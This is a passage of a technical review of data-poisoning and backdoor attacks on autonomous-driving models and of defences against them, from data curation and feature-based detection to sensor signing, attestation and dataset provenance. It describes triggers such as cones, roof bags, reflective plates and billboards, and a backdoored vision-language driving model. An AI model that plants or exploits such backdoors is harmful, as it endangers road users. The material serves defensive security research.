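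For the physical test, the researchers mounted a LiDAR sensor on a real car and drove it towards a Honda saloon with a large cargo bag on its roof. They recorded 187 frames from different directions, at distances between 30 and 5 metres. The basic attack hid the Honda in 96% of the frames, and the version with fake cars hid it in 94%. With an exercise ball, the rates were 97% and 89%. When the researchers replaced the bag used in training with a suitcase, the rates fell to 76% and 65%.

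Both attacks did better here than on KITTI, probably because the test was easier. It involved one target car, and frames from the same approach look much alike, so the 187 frames amount to far fewer than 187 independent trials. The researchers scored the detector's output but did not test whether the car would have braked. They also note that a camera or radar might still detect the hidden car.

### Language models, prediction and control

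Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes camera images and outputs text, such as a recommendation to slow down. *Physical Backdoor Attack Can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates BadVLMDriver, an attack that makes such a model recommend a dangerous action, such as sudden acceleration, when an ordinary object like a red balloon is in view. The attacker edits the balloon into training images and pairs them with the dangerous recommendation, so this attack also relies on changing files and labels.

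A trigger can also be the way another vehicle moves. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2024) used such a trigger against networks that predict where other road users will go. An attacker could perform the movement on a public road and leave nothing behind, but the researchers introduced it by altering recorded data. The racing-game experiment by Kalra and colleagues, on networks that steer or brake directly, also altered recorded data, changing the images but keeping the recorded actions.

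### Why false labels make the attack easier

Twenty photographs of real cones may not be enough to poison a lane detector, because these attacks rely heavily on false labels. In Han and colleagues' poisoned images, the label follows a different path from the painted lines, so a network that ignores the cones keeps making a large error.

An attacker could instead put the same cones beside real left-hand bends, which an annotator would label correctly. The painted lines already predict that label, so using the cones as well would barely improve a detector that is about 95% accurate. This attacker would probably need many more examples than the one in *Bait and Switch*, whose target was a classifier that performed poorly in a new town.

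Researchers could test this cheaply by putting cones at real bends, labelling the recordings correctly, retraining a detector and then moving the cones to a straight road. None of the lane studies did this. They show that networks can learn such triggers and that ordinary objects can activate them, but each assumes the attacker has access that a person on the street doesn't have.

| Study | What the tests establish | Access the attacker needed |
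|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, traffic signs | A sticker can act as a trigger with less than 1% loss of clean accuracy, and part of the fault survives retraining for another country | The whole training process |
| Han and colleagues, redrawn lane lines | 20 to 100 poisoned images among 3,626 are enough, and real cones can activate the fault | Image files and labels |
| Han and colleagues, shrunken images | A label can look correct to an annotator and be false for the network | Single pixels in image files, and knowledge of the shrinking method |
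| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, BadLANE | Varied patterns of mud can act as triggers, and a small robot with the backdoor usually left its lane when it met them | Training images, labels and the type of detector |
| Liao and colleagues, DBALD | Natural-looking edits can teach the trigger, with 57% to 62% success on photographs of real objects | The training set, labels and the detector's design |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, LiDAR | A bag on a real car's roof hid the car in 94% to 96% of frames | The attacker's own recordings and the detector's design, plus labels for the basic version |

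## What data curation can catch

Once the recordings have labels, a developer can delete suspicious recordings before training and inspect the network afterwards. Both defences depend on some difference between poisoned and clean examples. An attacker who edits files usually leaves several differences, such as false labels or unnatural pixels. If the attacker just puts an object in the street, the only difference may be that the object coincides with a label more often than it should.

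### Duplicates and outliers

The simplest defence is to remove near-copies. Software converts each image into a list of numbers describing its content, called a feature vector, and keeps one image from each group with very similar vectors. This works against repetitive poison. If all 200 planted recordings in the earlier invented example came from one site, only a handful might remain.

Removing near-duplicate images does little when the clean data are equally repetitive. *Bait and Switch* used about 1,000 images of each traffic light in town B. Keeping 100 per light would remove nine tenths of both the billboard images and the others, so three billboards would still account for 8% of the set.

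Outlier removal deletes the examples that are least like the rest, on the assumption that poison looks unusual. But a developer who has searched millions of miles of driving for unusual scenes doesn't want to delete them. Suppose 50,000 clips include 200 planted ones and 300 genuine scenes that are just as rare. Deleting the strangest 1% could remove every planted clip, but it would remove all 300 genuine scenes too.

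Labels can make the check more selective. Deep k-NN deletes a training example if its label differs from the most common label among the images closest to it in the network's representation. This can catch a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. It can also catch some clean-label poison, if the attacker has edited the pixels so that the network represents the image like one from another class. A green light beside a picture of a dog passes the check because it lies among other green lights with the same label.

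Chaeeun Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested several defences on CIFAR-10, hiding 500 edited images among its 50,000 training images. (Xingshuo Han led the traffic-cone study.) Deep k-NN found an average of 19 to 219 of the 500, depending on the attack. EPIC, which drops examples that affect training differently from the rest, deleted about 20,000 images when the researchers trained networks from scratch, but fewer than 100 of those were poisoned.

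Both methods still cut that attack's success rate from at least 75% to 10% or less, so an attack can fail even when most of its poison stays in the training set. But each rate comes from only 20 trials, and the attacker wanted the network to misclassify a single chosen image. Removing part of the poison may do less against a backdoor that any image with the trigger can activate.

### Limits on one place or period

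A developer can also cap the number of examples from any one place. With a cap of five per site, the 200 planted recordings would shrink to five if they all came from one site, or to 100 if they came evenly from 20 sites. The attacker would need 40 sites to keep all 200. A cap makes the attack harder without the developer having to identify any poisoned recordings, and it works the same way whatever the planted object looks like.

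Capping the number of examples from each site assumes that the attacker can reach only a few sites. The cap also removes useful data about objects found in only a few places. If a certain kind of tram signal stands at just eight junctions, a cap of five leaves 40 examples of it. The developer could exempt those junctions, but they would then be the best places for an attacker to target.

Limiting the share of a site's examples that can come from any one month has a similar effect. If the limit is a twelfth, an attacker has to keep a billboard in place for seven months to affect more than half of the examples. But the network will also be slower to learn new road layouts and signs. Both kinds of limit depend on each recording's position and time being correct. None of the studies discussed here measured how far such limits reduce an attack's success.

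### Looking for poison in the network's features

Other methods use a network already trained on the suspect data. If the network learned to recognise a trigger, its internal features may separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

Tran, Li and Madry proposed one such method, spectral signatures, in 2018. For every example with a given label, such as "green", software records a feature vector rᵢ from one of the network's last layers. It subtracts the average vector r̄ and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. Each example then gets a score:

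sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

The developer deletes the highest-scoring examples, typically 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples, and trains a new network on the rest.

This works only if poison is the largest source of variation. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and lies a distance d from the clean ones, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose d is 5, the clean examples have a variance of 1 in that direction, and the difference between day and night produces a variance of 4 in another. With 20% poisoned, the variance in the poison's direction is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 + 1 = 5, and the poisoned images get the highest scores. With 2% poisoned, it is only about 1.5, which is less than 4, so the method deletes night scenes instead if they are the minority.

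SPECTRE, a later method, reduces this problem by estimating the ordinary variation in each direction and rescaling the data so that this variation is equal in every direction. In the example, the day–night direction would then have a variance of 1, and the poison's variance of 1.5 would stand out.

Activation clustering also works on one label at a time. Software records the activations that the training images produce in the network's last hidden layer and usually compresses them to a few dimensions. A clustering algorithm then splits each label's examples into two groups, and the developer treats the smaller group as suspect. The reasoning is that the network classifies a stop sign falsely labeled "speed limit" by its sticker and a real speed limit sign by its printed number, so the two should produce different activations.

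The algorithm splits each label's examples into two groups even when none are poisoned, so a small group may just contain rainy scenes. If about half of a label's examples are poisoned, group size no longer shows which group is poisoned. Poisoned examples are also harder to separate when their labels are correct, because a poisoned image of a green light contains a real green lamp as well as the trigger.

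Han and colleagues tested these methods against four clean-label backdoors, each present in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images. *Narcissus* uses an optimised pattern, while the three "Wicked" attacks use fixed triggers placed in carefully chosen images. The table gives attack success rates, including those for SAGE, the researchers' own method.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
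|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated one backdoor but had almost no effect on the other three, so stopping one attack is weak evidence that a method will stop another. Another method, FLARE, brought all four below 11%, but it deleted so much data that accuracy on clean images fell to between 46% and 55%.

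Developers would need to adapt these methods to street scenes with many labelled objects and to lane detectors, which have no classes. They could analyse each labelled box separately or group lanes by curvature, but none of these experiments tested either approach.

### Whether synthetic data dilutes poison

Developers often enlarge a training set with altered or synthetic examples, a practice called augmentation. Some researchers have suggested that this also cleans the data, since a generator mostly reproduces common features and should leave out rare poison. Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues tested this idea on LiDAR-style point clouds in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks*, presented at the SECRYPT 2026 security conference.

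The researchers took two classes of object from ModelNet, a collection of computer-made shapes, with 1,500 training shapes in each. They poisoned one class by deleting half the points from some of its shapes, at rates of up to 40%, apparently measured within that class. They trained one classifier directly on these shapes. For another, they first trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to imitate its training examples, and replaced the poisoned class with the GAN's output.

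The GAN made the damage worse. At a 40% poisoning rate, the classifier missed an additional 5.8% of test objects without the GAN and 17.6% with it. At a 10% rate, the increases were 1.2% and 6.4%. Lazrag and colleagues calculate these percentages over all test objects, but only half belonged to the attacked class. Within that class, the increases at the 40% rate were about 12% and 35%.

A GAN is therefore not a dependable way to clean data, but the result doesn't extend to every kind of augmentation. The cropping in the semi-supervised experiments described earlier often removed small triggers. Lazrag and colleagues tested only one generator and a crude form of degradation, and they used no trigger. They also estimated that the effect on a vehicle's decision-making rises from 4% to 13%, but they set some of the links between functions in their model by hand. They didn't test a vehicle or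 train the classifier on driving recordings.

### Cleaning with a few verified examples

SAGE starts from a small set of images that an expert has confirmed to be clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10 the set had 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Han and colleagues trained a separate network on a different image collection to give images with the same label similar feature vectors. They then used it to compare every remaining training image with the verified ones:

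ĝ = Σ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the image's similarity to verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number τ controls how much more weight the closest matches get. SAGE deletes an image if ĝ is at least 0.5.

Since clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by ten to one, an image has to be much more similar to the poisoned ones before SAGE deletes it. If the image has one similarity score with every clean example and another with both poisoned ones, the second score must exceed the first by at least ln(10)/τ. The paper's appendix gives τ as about 13.0 in one table and 3.5 in another, for what seems to be the same configuration. The required gap would be 0.18 with the higher τ and 0.65 with the lower, on a scale where identical vectors score 1.

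Against the attacks on a single chosen image, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and reduced attack success to 5% or less. It deleted between 769 and 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean. Losing that many images from a set of 50,000 is tolerable, but it would do more harm if the clean ones were the only examples of something rare.

On Tiny ImageNet, a more varied dataset, SAGE detected only about half of the 250 poisoned images. Attack success still fell from 30% to 10%, but that was a drop from six successes to two in 20 trials. Backdoors were harder to suppress, with success rates between 13% and 46%, as the table shows.

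The method depends on poisoned images resembling each other. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could vary the images more, perhaps making each one less effective, but they leave testing this to future work. They also found that the clean examples have to cover every class. When they chose the examples at random instead, SAGE deleted roughly eight to ten times as many good images. A fleet would need similar coverage of weather, regions, cameras and road types, so 22 examples would hardly be enough.

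Finding the verified examples may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered pixels but unchanged labels. Other defences rely on 100 to 1,000 images that are supposed to be entirely clean. In the same experiment, the performance of five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of those images were poisoned. SAGE needs fewer verified images, but Han and colleagues didn't test it with a poisoned image among them.

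A planted object leaves no altered pixels for an expert to find. Confirming the poison means establishing that someone put the object there to influence training. An expert might do this by visiting the site or noticing the same object at several others. SAGE could help find related recordings, but only after somebody had discovered the attack. A classifier trained to find the object, like the ones developers use to search for tyres on the road, might then find those recordings more directly.

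### Comparing and inspecting trained networks

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) compares a network trained on data known to be clean with one trained on suspect data. Each network is used to compute a p-value for an image x and a possible label y. The p-value is roughly the share of reference examples that fit their own labels at least as badly as x fits y. A p-value near zero means that y would be a very surprising label for x.

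Their test takes the smaller of the two p-values for each label, then the largest result over all labels:

p(x) = maxᵧ min(p_clean(x, y), p_suspect(x, y))

Suppose a stop sign has a sticker on it. The clean network gives "stop" a p-value of 0.80 and "speed limit" 0.02, while the suspect network gives them 0.03 and 0.90. For each label, the smaller p-value is 0.03 for "stop" and 0.02 for "speed limit", so p(x) is 0.03 if no other label's smaller p-value is higher. With a threshold ε of 0.05, the test flags the image because no label is plausible under both networks.

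For independent datasets that meet the test's assumptions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. The claim that the test detects every effective attack is less impressive, because it follows almost directly from how Esfandiari and colleagues define "effective". Their definition requires the clean data to rule out the attacker's label and the suspect data to rule out every other label, which is the disagreement the test checks for.

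The researchers tried the test on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs, poisoning images by adding small digital patches and changing the labels. At a poisoning rate of 1% of the GTSRB training set and a threshold of 0.05, the test missed 1.7% of the poisoned test images and flagged no clean ones. At a rate of 0.01%, it missed 27.5%, and the attack still succeeded 88% of the time. The poisoning rates understate the total because the researchers chose new images to poison in each of 100 passes through the data. A rate of 0.01% could therefore affect up to 1% of the images over the full training run.

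A clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 that made small changes to 1.1% of the training images succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts. The detection test missed 9% of the attacked images and raised false alarms on 3% of clean ones.

The experiments applied the test to new images in which the trigger contradicted the true label. A developer checking the recordings from *Bait and Switch* has no such images yet, because the dog appears beside a green lamp. Both networks output "green", and nothing looks wrong until the attacker swaps the pictures. Esfandiari and colleagues say their definition doesn't cover attacks that add examples to create a spurious correlation. They expect their approach to detect such attacks too, but leave the details for later work.

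A fleet developer would also struggle to find a suitable clean reference. New recordings are useful because they differ from the previous training set, which is the obvious choice of reference. In town B, an old network that misread a third of the lights would disagree with a correctly retrained one, so the test could flag the improvement as poisoning.

Neural Cleanse inspects a network without needing a reference. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that would make images of other classes receive that label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the network probably has a backdoor leading to it. The method does not work on lane detectors, and it would probably also fail for the billboards, because each of the three colours has its own animal and no label would stand out.

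A suspicious patch also doesn't prove that anybody poisoned the data, because Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in ordinary networks. The developer would still want to repair the fault, but couldn't tell from the patch alone which recordings to remove, or whether any were to blame.

### Why planted objects are harder to find

In the detection and cleaning experiments above, no car or camera recorded a planted object for the training set. SAGE used datasets of small photographs, and Lazrag and colleagues used computer-generated shapes. The GTSRB tests came closest to driving data, but their patches were added digitally.

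*MOBA*, an AAAI 2026 paper on LiDAR backdoors by Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, uses driving recordings and a real object, but it presents an attack and tests no defence. The trigger is an 8-by-12-inch metal plate on a car's rear window. It is coated with titanium dioxide, a white pigment that scatters laser light well, and has "Baby on Board" stickers to make it look ordinary. The researchers poisoned the KITTI dataset by inserting simulated laser points and shrinking or removing the labelled boxes. They used the real plate only when testing the trained networks, on about 500 recordings of their own. In one test, 95% of the boxes around cars with the plate disappeared.

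Chaturvedi and colleagues call for defences that take materials into account. A developer could look for objects that look ordinary in camera images but return unusually bright laser reflections, though number plates and road signs would cause many false alarms. A filter for the brightness of titanium dioxide would also miss an attack that used random brightness values. When the researchers gave the simulated points such values, the attack still succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 96% for carefully modelled values.

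Poisoning is even harder to detect when it uses a real plate or billboard in the street, because the image is authentic, the label can be correct and the developer wants to keep rare scenes. The only evidence left is the relationship between the object and the label, so a useful test has to change or compare that relationship.

### Testing for the billboard attack

Several such tests would suit the billboards, but neither Patel and colleagues nor the other researchers discussed here tried them. The tests below are therefore proposals, with expected results based on the published accuracies.

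One is to compare sites. Liu and colleagues write the spurious correlation behind a trigger as a difference between environments:

P(Y | Z, E = poisoned) ≠ P(Y | Z, E = ordinary)

A developer can treat each traffic light as an environment and measure how well its surroundings predict its colour. They would cover the lamp in every image and train a small classifier to guess the colour from what remains. At an ordinary light, the classifier should be right somewhat more often than the one third expected by chance, because stopped cars and crossing pedestrians are clues to the colour. At a light where the attacker's billboard acts as the trigger, it should be right almost every time.

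If three of the 37 lights are poisoned, they will stand out from the rest, but if all of them are, the relationship is the same everywhere and comparing the lights won't reveal the poisoning. The developer might still notice that the scores are implausibly high, but only if they know the typical scores for ordinary lights, for example from another town the attacker hasn't reached.

Curators can also hold out whole locations, training on some lights and testing on others, whereas a random split would put images of the same light in both sets. But with three poisoned lights, the results could look normal whichever set contains them. If they are in the training set, the many clean lights there should still teach the network to read lamps. If they are in the test set, the network has trained on clean data and the billboards won't affect it.

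Testing at held-out locations should work best when many traffic lights are poisoned but some aren't. A network that depends heavily on billboards may then do badly at held-out lights without them. If every light has a billboard with the same pictures, the network can use the same cues at the held-out lights, so it passes the test.

Masking avoids the need for clean sites. The developer covers everything except the traffic light and checks whether the suspect network's output changes. Any network may do worse on masked images, so the developer should run the same test on a network trained on trusted data. A much larger drop in accuracy for the suspect network would suggest that it was using the surroundings.

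But masking can miss a network that has learned to use both the lamp and the billboard. Such a network may read the lamp correctly when the billboard is covered, but rely on the billboard when the two conflict. To test for this, the developer can cut the lamp out of a red-light image and paste it over the lamp in a green-light image from the same place. This reproduces the attacker's swap even if the developer doesn't know that the billboard matters. Pasting one red lamp over another shows how much of any drop in accuracy comes from the editing itself.

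When Patel and colleagues poisoned three lights, accuracy at those lights was 77% after the swap. If accuracy at the other 34 stayed at the clean network's 98.25%, the average across all 37 would be about 96.5%, a drop small enough to overlook. The developer should therefore check accuracy at each light separately.

| Test | 3 of 37 lights poisoned | Many poisoned, some clean | All 37 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
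| Compare sites with the lamp covered | Poisoned lights stand out | Two groups of lights appear | Fails without an outside reference |
| Hold out whole locations | Probably passes | May show a drop | Passes if the pictures match |
| Mask everything except the light | May show a drop at three lights | May show a wider drop | May show a drop |
| Paste in a lamp of another colour | Drop at three lights | Wider drop | Large drop |

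These tests are possible because a traffic light's colour changes while the street around it stays the same, and the developer knows which part of the image should determine the answer. Masking wouldn't expose a sticker on a stop sign or a bag on a car's roof, because the trigger is on the object the developer leaves visible.

Lanes are harder still. A left-hand bend stays the same from one visit to the next, so the developer won't have images of the same place with different labels to compare. They could digitally remove the barrels and see whether the predicted line moves, but only if they already suspected the barrels. Software could instead remove each detected object in turn, but many of the resulting shifts in the line would be harmless, because barriers and parked cars are legitimate cues to the lane's position where the paint has worn away.

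## What provenance checks can prove

A provenance check establishes where a recording came from and whether anyone has altered it since, while statistical tests look for poison in its content. The image sensor passes frames to a computer in the car, the car compresses them and uploads a clip, and the developer stores, labels and trains on it. An attacker could swap or edit the data at any of these handovers, so one check can't cover them all.

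### From the sensor to the car's computer

Car cameras commonly send their frames over an interface called CSI-2, which in its basic form neither encrypts nor authenticates them. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away*, a proposal for cameras in general, that shops openly sell adapters that turn a laptop's video output into a valid CSI-2 signal. A car owner who could reach the wiring might use one to feed in video of a street that doesn't exist.

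The MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind the interface, has written specifications to prevent this. In its *MIPI Camera Security Framework*, the sensor and the car's computer first authenticate each other. The sensor then sends its data with a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. The computer recomputes the tag and can reject data that don't match. Jang's similar design also numbers the frames so that an attacker can't record valid ones and replay them later.

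This check defends against an attacker because it uses a secret key. MIPI Alliance also specifies checksums and frame counters, but these are meant to detect transmission errors and lost frames. An attacker who alters a frame can compute a new checksum for it.

Manufacturers can protect all, part or none of a frame, and can change this choice from one frame to the next. A developer who knows that a car uses the framework therefore can't tell from that alone which pixels are protected. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes a further specification, released in December 2025, that protects the commands sent to the sensor. Without it, an attacker might change the camera's settings without altering the frames.

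### Signing the clip

As Jang notes, MIPI's protection ends at the processor. The sensor's tags are of little use to the developer, because compression changes the pixels and the tags no longer match. The car's computer also shares the secret key, so it could have produced a valid tag itself. To make a digital signature, the device instead uses a private key that it doesn't share, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

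Apple has put such a key in the image sensor of a phone. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reported the feature when Apple announced it on 9 September. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, explain that the sensor generates its keys during manufacture and, according to Apple, never releases the private one. At capture it computes

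σ = Sign(R ‖ h)

R is the raw image, and h is a short fingerprint of the timestamp and device information. Changing any pixel of R invalidates the signature σ. Because the raw image still has to be turned into a viewable photograph, the phone uploads all of it to Apple's servers, which check the signature, process the image and sign the result.

Doing the same with video would be hard for cars. A two-megapixel camera recording 12 bits per pixel produces 3 megabytes per frame. At ten frames per second, a 20-second clip from eight such cameras would come to 4.8 gigabytes before compression.

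It is more practical for the car to check the sensor's tags, compress the video and then sign the clip. Jang proposes doing this in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system. If ordinary software signs the clip, the signature shows only that the software received those pixels from somewhere. The private key also needs protection, because an attacker who has it could sign any video. Jang cites the security firm ElcomSoft, which extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras.

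### Checking the car's software

A developer also wants to know that the car is running approved software. In remote attestation, hardware in the car signs a measurement of the software, usually a hash, which is a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The developer accepts the car if the signature is valid and the measurement matches an approved version.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with two server programs that processed 27 photographs. Both passed attestation and returned identical images, but one secretly kept enough information to reconstruct a small version of each photograph. They had put both programs on the approved list, so attestation worked as designed. A car could also pass while running approved software with a flaw that lets its owner insert false video.

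Attestation also applies only to the moment of the check. *Vronicle* (2021) describes a phone video system that addresses this by running one check before recording and another afterwards. The app creates a new signing key, ties it to both checks, signs the video and erases the key. An attacker might still alter the phone after the first check and restore it before the second, so the paper also describes a version that runs the camera app inside a trusted execution environment.

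### Genuine recordings of staged scenes

If a clip passes every check so far, the developer knows which device recorded it and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether somebody arranged the scene. A signed recording of the dog billboard beside a green light is as authentic as one of an ordinary advertisement. The scene-only attacker doesn't have to break any of these protections, because none of them prevents someone from arranging what the camera records.

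A car owner can exploit the same gap by holding a screen in front of the lens. Gupta and Passerone describe attacks that use electronic displays to show driving cameras fake pedestrians or speed limits. The camera would sign those images like any others. A developer should be able to detect a small screen close to one lens by comparing that camera's images with data from the car's other cameras, radar or LiDAR. A large roadside display is harder to rule out because every sensor would correctly record a display.

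Signed locations have a similar weakness. A satellite receiver computes its position from radio signals, and an attacker can transmit false ones. The signature then shows only that the position wasn't changed after signing, not that it was correct. An attacker could use false positions to get around the limits on how many recordings can come from one place.

### From upload to trained network

When a clip arrives, the developer can store its hash. A version record lists the hashes of all the clips and labels in a training set, and a hash of that list identifies the version. If an employee later changes 60 labels, the recomputed hash of the list won't match the original. The developer has to keep the original hash where that employee can't replace it, for example in a log that only allows additions.

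Hashes don't protect against a label that was false from the start. If an annotator enters a false label in the usual way, the record will accurately preserve it, though the record can also include the annotator's name.

A version record also doesn't prove that the developer's staff trained the network on the listed data and nothing else. To prove it, they could save the network's parameters at intervals, along with the order of the examples and any random choices. A reviewer would repeat some stretches of training and check that each leads to the next saved parameters.

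Suppose training is divided into 1,000 stretches and a dishonest engineer added undeclared images in ten of them. A reviewer who repeats 50 stretches at random has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, using 5% of the original computation. The reviewer might still miss the added images, because processors round numbers slightly differently and near matches have to be accepted. Attested hardware could run the whole training instead, but attestation would again identify the training program without proving that it behaves properly.

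Even a perfect proof would show only that the network came from the declared data. If that data includes the 200 planted clips, the proof would confirm that the network was trained on them.

| Check | Scene-only attacker | Attacker who controls a participating car | Attacker who can edit files or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor authentication | No effect | Can block a replaced camera or inserted video, but not a screen in front of the lens | No effect after upload |
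| Signature made in the car | No effect | Exposes later edits, unless the attacker has the key or controls what the car signs | Exposes edited clips, but not false labels added later |
| Attestation of the car's software | No effect | Exposes altered software at the time of the check, but not flaws in approved software | No effect |
| Dataset hashes and version records | No effect | No effect on clips that were false on arrival | Expose later changes, but not labels that were false from the start |
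| Proof of training data | No effect | No effect | Can expose undeclared examples, but not poison in the declared set |

### When the attacker owns a car in the fleet

Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested what a minority of malicious cars could do. In federated learning, cars keep their recordings and send model updates. The server sends out the current network, each car trains it on its own recordings, and the server averages the results:

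θ_new = (1/n) Σ θ_c

Here θ_c is the set of parameters that car c sends back, and n is the number of cars in that round. Sending parameters instead of images saves bandwidth and storage, and the images never leave the car.

The researchers simulated 40 cars, four of them malicious. They trained a network to predict a car's path as 17 points, using images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a European driving collection. In each of 30 rounds, the server picked ten cars at random, each with 60 new images. The malicious cars pasted a red square into 30% of their images and moved the last five points of the path so that it turned right. On average, about 3% of the training images contained the square, but each round had a 30% chance of including no malicious cars.

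Without a defence, the poisoned network's average error was 3.19 on ordinary test images and 3.52 on the same images with the square, a gap of 0.33. With six defences, the gap ranged from 0.06 to 0.39. Garg and colleagues conclude that no defence effectively countered the attack, although elsewhere they call two of the six effective.

These averages are hard to interpret. Garg and colleagues don't report how an unpoisoned network did on images with the square, so some of the gap may come from the square covering part of the scene. A small gap also doesn't show that a defence worked. The researchers inspected the predictions of the network produced by the defence with a gap of 0.06 and found that it still turned when the square appeared.

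In another test, on a real street, a person held up a computer screen showing the trigger pattern. The predicted path veered right, the opposite of the intended direction. The comparison image was the same photograph with both the person and the trigger edited out. The test covered only one scene and did not include an unpoisoned network.

In another attack, the malicious cars trained their parameters to increase the error while staying close to an honest car's parameters. The attack ruined the network despite several defences that compare updates with each other, but had almost no effect when the server tested the updates on its own images and excluded the four most harmful cars in each round.

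That second attack doesn't work against a fleet that uploads recordings, because the owners never send parameters. Garg and colleagues note that manipulating parameters can reproduce any data-poisoning attack. Data poisoning can't reproduce every parameter manipulation, so an attacker in federated learning is more powerful than one who can only send clips. Receiving clips also helps the developer, because people and software can inspect them before training.

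The red-square attack is closer to the customer fleets described earlier, since the malicious cars trained normally on altered images and paths. But they made up 10% of the simulated fleet, which would be 174,000 cars among the 1.74 million active FSD customers that Teslarati reports. Garg and colleagues also divided the images among the cars at random. Real cars see different regions and weather, so honest updates would differ more, and a malicious one might be harder to detect.

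Sensor authentication and signing could stop an owner from pasting squares into uploaded images. If the LiDAR had the same protection, they would also stop an owner from adding laser points to recordings, as in the LiDAR study. Neither check would stop an owner from putting a real red square beside a junction and turning right whenever it was in view. Garg and colleagues' experiment took the correct path from the car's own position record. On a real road, that record would accurately show a right turn, and the images would also be genuine.

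A developer can cap the number of clips from each car to limit how much one owner contributes. The cap requires reliable vehicle identities, which signatures can provide. It is weaker against someone who controls many cars.

### Tracing clips after a discovery

Provenance records become much more useful once someone finds a planted object. Suppose a road worker reports identical pairs of barrels at several bends. The developer can search for every clip recorded near those bends while the barrels were there, then check whether the clips came from many cars or only a few.

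The developer can use version records to trace which training sets contained the clips, which networks trained on those sets and which software updates included those networks. The developer also has to check any labelling model that trained on the clips, because its errors may have spread to recordings from other places. A developer that keeps only the latest training set may be unable to tell which cars are still running an affected version.

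The developer can then retrain without the clips. It's safest to start from parameters saved before the model was trained on any of them, since Gu and colleagues' stop-sign backdoor partly survived retraining on clean data. Removing every clip from a given place and period will also remove harmless recordings, but cars can usually record the place again once the barrels are gone.

Retraining can also help establish the cause. The developer could train one network without the suspect clips and another without the same number of comparable clips from elsewhere. If only the first stops reacting to barrels, the suspect clips were probably responsible. If both still react, the fault may be a natural backdoor, or the search may have missed some planted clips.

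If a signing key is stolen, the developer needs to stop accepting clips signed with it. Husain and Nguyen describe a comparable step in Apple's system, where the server checks whether Apple has revoked a device's credentials before it signs a photograph. Older clips are harder to handle, because a thief can sign a new video with an old date. Apple's system uses timestamps that set an earliest and a latest possible time of capture. A developer with similar timestamps could keep clips from before the theft, but otherwise every clip from that car would be suspect.

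### Anonymised and deleted locations

A search by place needs location data, which can also reveal where a customer lives and works. Abbaspour and colleagues list GPS coordinates among the metadata needed to interpret a driving dataset, but they also call for anonymisation or pseudonymisation to comply with privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR. A developer who deletes coordinates after a year can't use them to trace a backdoor discovered after 18 months.

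Coarser locations solve only part of the problem. Suppose the developer rounds positions to one-kilometre squares, the 200 planted clips come from 20 squares, and each square supplied 500 clips during the relevant period. The search would return 10,000 clips, and somebody would still have to find the 200 planted ones or discard all 10,000.

Another option is to replace each small area with a code computed from its location and a secret key. Clips from one junction would share a code, so the developer could cap their number without seeing the location. If poisoning were discovered at a junction, whoever holds the key could compute its code and find the clips. But they could also compute codes for the whole map and recover everyone's locations, so a separate department or an outside body should hold the key. Vehicle identities need similar treatment.

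Blurring a face to anonymise an image changes the pixels, so the car's signature no longer matches. The developer has to check the signature before blurring the image, then sign a record linking the original's hash to the blurred copy. Once the original is gone, nobody can repeat the check, so the evidence depends on trusting the developer's record.

Federated learning avoids storing the images centrally, but an update can still reveal them. Husain and Nguyen used a known method to recover an image from the training signal of one artificial neuron. For a single image x and a suitable first layer,

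x = ∇_W ℓ / ∇_b ℓ

Here ∇_W ℓ and ∇_b ℓ measure how the error changes with the neuron's input weights and its constant term. The division recovered 64-by-64-pixel images almost perfectly. An update computed from many images, or a network of another design, might not allow such exact reconstruction, so this is a warning about privacy rather than a practical way to trace poison.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of dataset records

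Abbaspour and colleagues describe the standard's dataset lifecycle as six stages: setting requirements, designing the dataset, building it, verifying it against the requirements, validating it for its intended use, and maintaining it. The developer should be able to trace each requirement to the work that implements it and the test that checks it. Their case study treats data as a safety-critical, explicitly versioned part of the product.

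The standard lists nine properties of a safe dataset, including traceability and integrity. Abbaspour and colleagues interpret traceability as keeping records that allow someone to reconstruct how a dataset was used. Such records would help in finding planted clips and affected networks. They define integrity as controls against data corruption or processing errors, a definition that doesn't specifically include attacks.

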